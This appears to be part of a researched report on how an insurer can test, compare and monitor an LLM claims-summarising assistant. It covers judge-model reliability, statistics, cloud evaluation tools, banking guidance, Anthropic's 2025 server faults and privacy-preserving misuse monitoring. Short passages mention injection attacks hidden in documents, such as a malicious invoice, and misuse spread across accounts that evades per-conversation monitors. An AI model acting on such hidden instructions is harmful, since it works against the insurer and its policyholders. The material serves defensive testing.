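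LLM judges vary widely in how often they agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that judges agreed with experts 66–96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Such figures depend on what counts as agreement. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A judge is also more likely to agree with at least one expert when a study uses more of them.

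Legal tasks resemble insurance claims more closely because both involve applying written rules to facts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters graded answers to questions about statutes.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the other cases, it failed an answer that the humans had passed, so it would have given a pass rate of 62.1% instead of the humans' 72.0%.

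In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), another judge, GPT-4o, was too lenient when it graded other models' answers to a Polish legal exam. It gave higher marks than the human examiners, overlooked many legal and logical weaknesses, and barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. An insurer has to measure a judge's bias on its own tasks before correcting for it.

LLM judges may agree with each other and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, used three human annotators and three LLM judges. The judges' agreement on whether an answer was comprehensive was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the humans' agreement was only 0.09. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16–0.33. The humans agreed so little that no grader could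 have matched them all, so a vague criterion may have been part of the problem. The judges still ranked the study's three setups consistently, which would be enough for a customer who only needs to know which setup is best.

*BenGER* (2026) formally tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader on German legal problems. The model passed when people had written the answers but failed when models had written them. The result is tentative because only five reviewers took part, but it matters to the insurer because models will write all the summaries it grades.

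In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing pairs of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the difference could easily be chance, but the study shows why a customer should measure how often its experts agree with each other before blaming the judge for disagreeing with them.

A model used as a judge can also give the same response different scores on different runs. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, reports an experiment in which each of several models graded the same response 100 times at the setting meant to minimize randomness. GPT-4.1 gave it 3 out of 5 40 times and 4 out of 5 60 times. With a pass mark of 4, the response would have failed 40% of the time.

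Repeating the grading and averaging the scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias. When Dalerci and colleagues compared three judge models from different companies, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. One judge required explicit support for every claim in an answer, while another accepted reasonable inferences. The researchers found no significant evidence that judges favored answers from their own model.

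A better grading prompt can bring a judge's decisions closer to those of human experts. Microsoft tested two versions of a judge that decides whether an agent did what the user wanted, using 600 artificial conversations and a panel of seven human experts. Agreement with the experts rose from 66.0% to 75.7%, still well below the 89–93% agreement between people on pass-or-fail decisions. The new version was also more selective. If the study counted a pass as a positive result, the experts agreed with 90.5% of the new version's passes, up from 61.6%, but it passed only 62.2% of the responses they considered good, down from 83.3%. For an insurer, wrongly passing a summary is usually worse than wrongly failing one, so it might accept more rejections of good summaries in return for fewer bad ones passing.

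The insurer can check the judge by having two handlers independently grade the same 100 summaries, half from the old model and half from the new, and comparing the judge's grades with each handler's. It should count false passes and false failures separately. If the judge agrees with a handler on 90 of the 100, its true agreement rate could still be from about 83% to 94%.

### Setting the pass marks in advance

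The insurer should write down its pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who likes the new model can see that it scored 88% and then set the pass mark at 87%.

The test needs separate pass marks for the claims that matter most. Suppose it includes 60 disputed claims, where the policyholder and the insurer disagree about what the policy covers, and the old model handles about 90% of such claims acceptably. An equally good new model would pass 54 on average, but could do worse by chance. A pass mark of 51 would reject an equally good model about 7% of the time and accept a model whose true pass rate had fallen to 75% about 5% of the time. A higher pass mark would reject more bad models but also more good ones, so the insurer has to decide which mistake is worse.

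### Reading the results of 400 claims

Suppose the old model passes 340 of the 400 claims (85%) and the new one passes 352 (88%). The new model passes 30 claims that the old one failed, but fails 18 that the old one passed.

McNemar's test uses only these 48 changed claims, because the others don't help to distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

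(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

The p-value is about 0.08, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for small samples, gives about 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the pass rate runs from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. The new model is probably better on average, but the insurer can't be confident. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real gain of 3 points, it would need about 1,000 claims if the models differed as often as they do here.

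Grading errors add to this uncertainty. A judge that agreed with people 88.3% of the time would misgrade about 47 of the 400 summaries from each model, nearly as many as the 48 claims that changed. Handlers should regrade all 48, along with a random sample of the others. The insurer should also run the old model twice. If 40 claims change between those two runs, many of the 48 changes are probably random too.

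Now suppose that all 18 regressions are among the 60 disputed claims.

| Claims | Number | Old model passes | New model passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 60 | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) | −18 |
| Other | 340 | 286 (84%) | 316 (93%) | +30 |
| All | 400 | 340 (85%) | 352 (88%) | +12 |

The new model's decline on disputed claims doesn't show in the average because there are almost six times as many other claims, and its gains on those more than make up for its losses. The overall result is uncertain because these two large effects mostly cancel out, but the result for each group is clear. If the models were equally good at disputed claims, the chance of all 18 changes going the same way would be about 1 in 130,000.

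The insurer would have less reason to trust this pattern if it had found it by searching through dozens of groups, because some group will usually look bad by chance. A result this extreme would still be too large to explain that way, but a drop from 90% to 82% might not be. The risk of being misled by chance is a good reason to name the important groups in advance.

The insurer shouldn't switch everything to the new model. The new model correctly summarizes 30 more ordinary claims than the old one, but 18 fewer disputed claims. Switching everything would therefore do more harm than good if a failure on a disputed claim costs more than 1.67 times (30/18) as much as a failure on an ordinary one. It very likely does, because a bad summary of a disputed claim can lead to a lawsuit.

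The insurer would probably do best to keep the old model for disputed claims and use the new one for the rest. On this test, the combination would pass 370 claims, or 92.5%. This works only if the insurer can recognize a disputed claim when it arrives, but some disputes begin only after the insurer makes an offer. Handlers could summarize doubtful cases themselves.

The old model won't be available forever, so the insurer also needs to find out why the 18 claims failed. The new model might be shortening its summaries by leaving out the customer's side, which a clearer instruction could fix. The insurer should then test the change on new disputed claims, because a good result on the same 60 would show only that it had fixed the failures it already knew about.

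### Cost and delay

A better model may not be worth its price. Suppose a handler earns $40 an hour and needs 15 minutes to correct each failed summary, so each failure costs $10. Lowering the failure rate by 3 percentage points would then save an average of 30 cents per claim, and the insurer would lose money if the new model cost 40 cents more per claim.

The insurer has to measure cost on its own documents, because a model with a lower listed price can cost more if it writes longer reasoning or needs several attempts. It should look at the slowest response times as well as the average. If one summary in 20 takes five minutes, handlers may stop using the assistant.

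Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, told the Observer that he would rather companies use the smallest model that can do a job and have another model check its output on important work. He said many companies' designs lack this check. This arrangement could be worthwhile for the insurer, but the second model is also an LLM judge, so its judgments need the same comparison with those of human graders.

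### What the cloud tools automate

All the major cloud providers now sell tools that run much of this process. According to AWS, Bedrock has built-in measures of correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the source documents. Customers can also write their own grading prompts and rating scales (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock RAG and Model Evaluations now support custom metrics*, 2025). Bedrock can grade answers from models hosted anywhere (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation LLM-as-a-judge is now generally available*, 2025), so the insurer could use the same judge to compare Astra on Bedrock with Claude on Azure.

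AWS describes the results as "human-like" in quality, though the studies of LLM judges suggest this is true only for some tasks. Bedrock also lets a company's own staff grade answers. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, says this option can show one reviewer two models' answers to the same prompt. It also says newer models may be available to answer questions before customers can choose them as judges.

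Microsoft Foundry lets customers give each criterion a weight. In an example from Microsoft, recognizing what the user wants has a weight of 9 and general quality a weight of 5. Weights are useful for tone and style, but the insurer shouldn't rely on them for serious errors, because good scores on other criteria could offset an invented exclusion.

Foundry can also compare two test runs using a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. Microsoft labels a difference "Inconclusive" if the p-value is 0.05 or more or if there are too few examples. The insurer's overall gain would get this label, but if the insurer compared the 60 disputed claims separately, Foundry would report a highly significant decline. To find that decline, the insurer has to know which claims to separate.

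The tools make it easy to run a test that is too small. In one tutorial, Microsoft reports a 100% success rate for an agent that counted the days until ten different holidays. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

To test safety, the insurer can use Foundry to generate attacks on its whole application, including instructions hidden in documents. This is a convenient way to start testing how the application handles the malicious invoice. But Microsoft warns that the service works best in English and doesn't replace manual red-teaming, and it wants a person to review the results before the customer deploys the application.

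Google Cloud automates more of the writing of grading criteria. It says its recommended method writes a list of specific pass-or-fail tests for each prompt, then grades the answer against them. A list for a storm claim might include the date of the damage and the repair cost. It could easily omit an insurer's unusual rule for flat roofs, because the service doesn't have the rule unless the insurer supplies it. Customers can generate the lists separately and review them before any grading, according to Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics*.

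Most of the model-based measures use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge (Google Cloud's *Gen AI evaluation service API*). This 2025 model is much weaker than those a customer would be testing in late 2026. Google Cloud says customers can tune the judge with their own reference data. An August 2025 copy of its *Gen AI evaluation service overview* lists evaluating the judge as an optional step, but the insurer should treat it as compulsory.

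| Step | What the tools can do | What the insurer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Run a model on an uploaded set | Choose the claims and check the correct answers |
| Criteria | Supply general measures or draft tests for each prompt | Add its own rules and decide which errors are unacceptable |
| Grading | Run code, an LLM judge or a human review | Compare the judge with its handlers |
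| Comparison | Calculate averages and, on Foundry, p-values | Name the important groups and set the pass marks |
| Cost and delay | Report prices and response times for some models | Add handlers' time and the cost of mistakes |

### Customers who test before launch

A few customers get to test a model before everyone else. Developers can learn things from them that in-house tests would miss, such as whether the model refuses legitimate requests from a particular industry or is too slow for a call center. These customers also use the model with messy files and old software that a developer would struggle to imitate.

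It is harder to establish how much early customers influence a release. Accounts of the restricted releases of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon don't mention any early customer's results. Early customers may still affect releases, because a developer can quietly fix a problem that a partner reported. Google Cloud's preview of Astra, however, came too late to influence OpenAI's original decision.

The insurer may know early customers better from their praise in launch announcements. When Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's models, Help Net Security quoted Yashodha Bhavnani, a vice-president at the software company Box, who welcomed combining them with Google Cloud's security and compliance. She didn't mention any test results. Box planned to offer the models to its own customers, so it had a commercial reason to praise them.

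In December, OpenAI named JPMorgan Chase as a user of its cybersecurity models on Bedrock. According to OpenAI, the bank's security team "aims to move faster" from spotting a possible weakness to evaluating a response. This shows that a large bank thought the models were worth using, but not whether they made the team faster.

Testimonials are weak evidence, if only because developers choose which customers to quote. If a model were an improvement for only 30% of companies, a developer with 20 randomly chosen early customers would still have a 96% chance of finding at least three satisfied ones to quote. A useful testimonial would give the number of tasks tested, the old model's score on them, and the tasks on which the new model did worse.

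If the insurer gets early access itself, it should save its 400 claims and run them again at general availability, since the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

### What banks have to validate

Banks tested financial models long before they used chatbots, and their regulators have published guidance on how to do it well. Three US federal agencies replaced their main guidance on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it. People with enough expertise, independence and authority to force changes should challenge the model. The guidance also applies to models from vendors, even if the vendor won't share its code or data.

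However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will default, but not Astra summarizing the same borrower's file. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

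Despite the exclusion, general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of generative AI, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly addressed the exclusion with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but covers ordinary uses such as customer service and lending.

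The OCC (2026) judges risk by the consequences of a failure rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. It says a simple agent that can start payments, for example, could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, none with fixed controls.

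The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes how often the framework uses words like "may" and "could". So these federal documents set no minimum number of test cases and no pass mark for a bank that uses Astra. A bank could still struggle to defend a lending assistant it had never tested on its own loans.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries a Reuters report that US regulators are asking banks how they limit and shut down their AI agents and track the agents' decisions. The Bank of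 England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

These documents don't bind an insurer, which has its own regulators, but independent challenge would improve its test. Because the team that built the claims assistant wants it to succeed, someone outside that team should choose the claims, hold the locked test set and have the authority to reject the assistant if its score on disputed claims falls to 60%.

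## How the checks work together after launch

The insurer tested the claims assistant for a few weeks, but the assistant will handle claims for months, on servers the insurer doesn't control, while the developer and the cloud provider keep changing their systems. Each of these companies can catch failures that the others missed, depending on what it can see.

### Who can see which failure

Some dangerous abilities stay hidden from customers because the version they get refuses requests that would reveal them. Only the developer and any outside evaluators it helps are likely to find these abilities.

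The developer may also be the only company that can spot misuse spread across many accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could be ordinary research, but together they might reveal a cyberattack. If the person used accounts at two companies, neither would see both questions.

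This kind of monitoring continues after release. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most external settings.

Other failures come from the servers of the host, the company that runs the model for a customer. The host may be the developer or a cloud provider. Amazon, for instance, runs the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that feeds requests to a model and returns its answers. If that engine had a fault, Amazon would have the records needed to trace it, but OpenAI probably wouldn't.

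Only the insurer knows that a plumber charged $4,200 rather than $2,400, or that the assistant should not have opened a medical file. Even the insurer may miss the second mistake if it doesn't record what the assistant does. According to the Observer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to keep such records and to name the people responsible for their agents. Van der Hout, the Forrester analyst, thinks the industry hasn't fully solved this problem for large companies whose agents run on several clouds with separate controls.

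| Failure | Who can usually trace it | Why the others may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability behind refusals | Developer and its outside evaluators | Customers get the version that refuses |
| Misuse across many accounts | Developer | Each customer sees only its own accounts |
| Fault in the servers | Host | The customer sees bad answers but not their cause |
| Misread invoice or wrong permission | Customer | The others lack the claim file and the insurer's rules |

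Users sometimes notice a failure before the company that can trace it. When Anthropic's servers developed faults in 2025, its users noticed before its engineers understood what was wrong.

### Anthropic's server faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that ran the models, so retesting the models on servers without these faults would not have revealed them.

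On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests between servers made the problem much worse.

| Where customers used Sonnet 4 | Share of requests sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | About 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
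| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% |

Misrouting in the worst hour on Anthropic's service was about 90 times as bad as at its peak on Bedrock. Some people had far more trouble than these averages suggest, because once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

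If the insurer had run its 400 claims on Bedrock when misrouting was at its peak, and requests were misrouted independently of one another, there would have been a 49% chance that none of the 400 was affected. The real chance was probably higher, because a user's later requests tended to return to the same server, which would have concentrated the errors among fewer users.

The other two faults didn't affect the cloud platforms. The first occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a claims handler would notice immediately. The second could produce mistakes that were much harder to spot.

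A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens. Under certain conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

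Suppose a policy excludes flood damage, and the model gives "excluded" a probability of 90%, "included" 6% and all other tokens 4%. If "excluded" disappears from the options, the software will pick "included" 60% of the time. The claims handler would then read a fluent summary that wrongly lists flood damage as included.

This fault was also intermittent. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as which operations had run beforehand. Anthropic had removed a workaround that had been hiding the problem since December 2024, because it thought the underlying cause was fixed.

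Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried them on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores didn't show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. At first it couldn't distinguish the users' complaints from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August because they persisted and became more frequent.

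This is good evidence that customers can catch faults that a developer's tests miss. It doesn't show how often they do, because companies rarely publish this much detail about their infrastructure, and Anthropic says it typically doesn't either.

### Why a model can differ between hosts

Anthropic runs Claude on AWS's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each type of chip needs its own optimizations, and a mistake in them may affect only the customers whose requests run on that type.

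Even correct code can produce slightly different results on different chips because computers round numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Later words depend on that choice, so two answers can differ from that point on. Usually the insurer just gets two wordings of the same summary. In Anthropic's case, some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, and they sometimes ranked different tokens as the most probable.

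Hosts also add their own software around a model. For example, Microsoft's default content filter could block a description of a violent injury that the same model would summarize elsewhere. A developer's safeguards can vary with how customers access the model, as OpenAI's monitor for Astra does.

Anthropic aims to provide the same quality on every platform and says it has strict standards for equivalence. It doesn't specify those standards in its postmortem, so a customer can't use them to check a particular host.

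The insurer can roughly compare the hosts itself by running its 400 claims twice on each. Suppose 40 results change between two runs on Bedrock. If about 40 also change between Bedrock and another host, the insurer has no evidence that the hosts differ, but if 90 change, the hosts probably do differ.

The insurer can't tell from this test which host is running the model as its developer intended. For that, it would need reference results, which it could produce itself for an open model by running the published weights. For Astra or Claude, the developer would have to provide them.

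### What a second check is worth

Suppose the developer misses 20% of defects and the customer misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the customer's test would reduce the share of defects that nobody catches from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

If the misses are correlated, the customer tends to overlook the same defects as the developer. With miss probabilities *p* and *q* and a correlation of *r*, the probability that both miss a defect is:

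*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With the figures above, this comes to 0.06 + 0.183*r*. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.15, two and a half times the 0.06 expected if the misses were independent. The table applies the formula to 1,000 defects, of which the developer misses 200.

| Correlation between misses | Defects both miss | Developer's misses that the customer catches |
|---|---|---|
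| 0 | 60 | 140 of 200 |
| 0.25 | 106 | 94 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 152 | 48 of 200 |
| 0.76 (the maximum for these miss rates) | 200 | 0 of 200 |

In every row, the customer's test finds 70% of all defects. But at a correlation of 0.5, it finds only 24% of the defects the developer missed, which are the only ones the insurer needed a second test to find. An insurer that looked only at the 70% could easily overestimate how much protection it was getting.

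If the developer and the customer use the same benchmark, both will miss any problem it leaves out. Using the same AI model as a grader has a similar effect. If that model fails to flag invented policy exclusions in well-written summaries, both companies will pass summaries with that error. Relying on the system card can be even worse. If the insurer skips a test because the developer reported a good result, it will miss every defect that the developer's version of the test missed.

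Two testers who share nothing can still have correlated misses because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are easy to find and half are hard. The developer misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, while the customer misses 5% and 55%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.38 × 0.55) / 2 = 10.5% of the defects, about the same as with a correlation of 0.25. Intermittent faults like the one in Anthropic's token selection are hard for every tester to find.

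Checks can also miss a fault because they run before it appears. If Anthropic and a customer had both tested Sonnet 4 in July 2025, neither would have found the routing fault, which began in August.

If the insurer concentrates on what the developer couldn't test, such as the insurer's own invoices, policy wordings and permissions, it would be best at finding the defects that the developer was most likely to miss. The share that both missed could then fall below the 6% expected if their misses were independent. But the insurer is almost certain to miss a hidden ability to help with biological weapons, so its test adds almost nothing there.

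### How a finding reaches the developer

If the claims assistant starts leaving out policy exclusions, the insurer should first check whether it has changed its own instructions or files, then run the same claims several times in case the fault is intermittent. A useful report would include the prompt, the answer, the exact model version, the host and the time.

An insurer that uses Astra on Bedrock may have to report a fault to AWS first, and AWS then has to work out whether its servers or OpenAI's model caused it. The report could stall if each company thinks the other is responsible. Running the same insurance claims through Astra on a second host would help to identify the cause.

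Users can send Anthropic reports through a command in Claude Code and a thumbs-down button in its apps. In 2025, the most helpful reports described specific changes, gave examples of unexpected behavior or showed patterns across different kinds of work. Anthropic still took 30 days from the start of the routing fault to deploy a fix, and about two more weeks to roll it out to every platform, finishing with Bedrock on 18 September.

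Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at customers' conversations, particularly ones nobody has reported as feedback, so the engineers couldn't easily examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. An insurer that keeps its data from the developer creates a similar problem, but the insurer could send a fictional claim that triggers the same error instead of a real medical report.

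A good report can also help other customers if the developer turns it into a permanent test. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra for hallucinations on cases users had flagged. Anthropic responded to the 2025 faults by developing evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

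### Pinned versions, retirement and withdrawal

Version pinning means asking for one exact version of a model rather than a name that automatically points to the latest. It protects the insurer from unannounced updates, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It also lets the insurer compare the old and new versions before switching.

But pinning a model doesn't prevent changes to the servers, filters or monitors around it. An insurer that had pinned Sonnet 4 in July 2025 could still have had requests sent to the wrong servers in August. So the insurer needs to retest its assistant regularly, even when nobody has announced a change.

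Running 100 old claims through the assistant every day would probably have exposed the routing fault at its worst, when about 16 of them would have been misrouted. At Bedrock's peak rate, only one would have been misrouted every five or six days, and Claude might have summarized it correctly anyway. The insurer should also track how often handlers correct the assistant's summaries, because real claims greatly outnumber test claims. A sudden rise in corrections would show the insurer where to look for a problem, though not what caused it.

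When a new version arrives, the insurer can run its saved claims on both versions, then give the new one a small share of real claims while it keeps the old one ready. It has to finish this work before the old version is retired. Grading 400 summaries from each version would take two handlers nearly two weeks of full-time work, and longer if the new version fails and the insurer has to rewrite its instructions.

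A withdrawal may leave no time for any of this, as with the US government's order against Fable in June 2026. Fable 5 later returned, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed it as generally available on 24 November. But a claims department can't stop work until a model returns, so the insurer needs an alternative it has already tested, or enough handlers to write the summaries themselves.

The alternative should preferably come from another developer. Having Fable on both Bedrock and Azure would help if one platform's servers failed, but not if Anthropic had to withdraw the model everywhere.

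An insurer can also lose the terms it relies on while a model stays available. Anthropic temporarily lets some eligible customers use its Fable models without Anthropic storing their data, but it can modify or withdraw that arrangement. If it did, an insurer with strict rules about medical records might have to stop using a model even though it still worked.

### Customers' privacy and the search for misuse

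Under zero data retention, the developer promises not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff can't review this content and that the company won't train models on it unless the customer opts in. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

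OpenAI's older safety systems could work under this promise because they checked each interaction separately. But they couldn't connect two harmless-looking questions from different conversations, like those in Houze's example, because that requires some record of the earlier conversation.

Anthropic first tried to solve the problem by keeping the data. From 9 June 2026, it required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also covered customers who had previously used Claude with zero retention through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by buying from a cloud provider. Anthropic's staff could review the stored data, but The Indian Express reports that only a small group of approved reviewers had access and that a tamper-proof log recorded every session.

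Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* called the data retention requirement a huge adjustment for businesses because it overrode their existing zero-retention agreements. Forrester also objected that Anthropic alone decided how sensitive the models' safeguards should be, without any real public governance. Anthropic had expected the requirement to be unpopular and thought it could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

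On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

Automated systems examine the stored interactions for signs of misuse. If they find a problem, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI sees only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share some of them with OpenAI to appeal.

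The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data company. It also cites The Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was trying to win over Anthropic customers who disliked the retention rule. That may well be true, but a buyer can't judge from it whether the system works.

### Objections to Private Safety Processing

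Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that the design is feasible but hard to verify. He also pointed out that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it stores some information. "Zero retention" therefore means that OpenAI keeps nothing it can read, but someone still keeps a record. The insurer might have to store prompts full of medical details and protect them from theft.

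Gogia also thinks the system moves the work of investigating misuse from OpenAI to the customer. A large bank already has staff for this, but a small insurer may not.

The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. Suppose the insurer also sells cover against cyberattacks. A claims handler might ask how criminals broke into a client's network, then which security tools would have detected them. This is almost the same pattern as in Houze's example, but the handler is only investigating a claim. OpenAI would see a category and a severity rating, neither of which would show that the work was legitimate. To explain, the insurer might have to share its client's confidential report on the break-in, the kind of document it wanted to keep from OpenAI.

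A dishonest customer, by contrast, would receive the full alert, learn what had given it away and have no reason to share the evidence. OpenAI could still close the account, but it would have to do so without reading the conversations. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the system would link conversations that different customers store separately, so it isn't clear how well the system can do this.

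Customers would find these claims easier to trust if they could check which software was handling their data. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support both privacy and safety. Confidential computing runs software in a part of the hardware that protects data even while the computer is using it. With remote attestation, the hardware provides cryptographic proof of which software is running there, and customers can check that proof before sending any data. This could show that only the approved scanner reads the prompts, though not that the scanner is good at recognizing misuse.

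### Where the two companies stand now

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of activity for serious misuse and stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic reading the data.

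Anthropic says the controls will be equivalent on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The system is free, but customers who store the data in their own cloud accounts pay their provider for storing and moving it. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, which suggests that the objections to the 30-day rule had some effect. The rule was still the default in late November, but some eligible customers had temporary zero retention until the new system was ready for them.

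By then, Anthropic's system was in beta, and OpenAI had started rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. On 25 November, OpenAI announced a closed trial of a companion product, Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to protect data while a model processes it. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that only a few customers have access and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical details, price or launch date.

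OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing in September, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Without one, customers can't check OpenAI's claim that it can find patterns of misuse in data its staff can't read. The insurer should also ask AWS whether the system covers Astra on Bedrock, since OpenAI doesn't mention Bedrock in its announcement.
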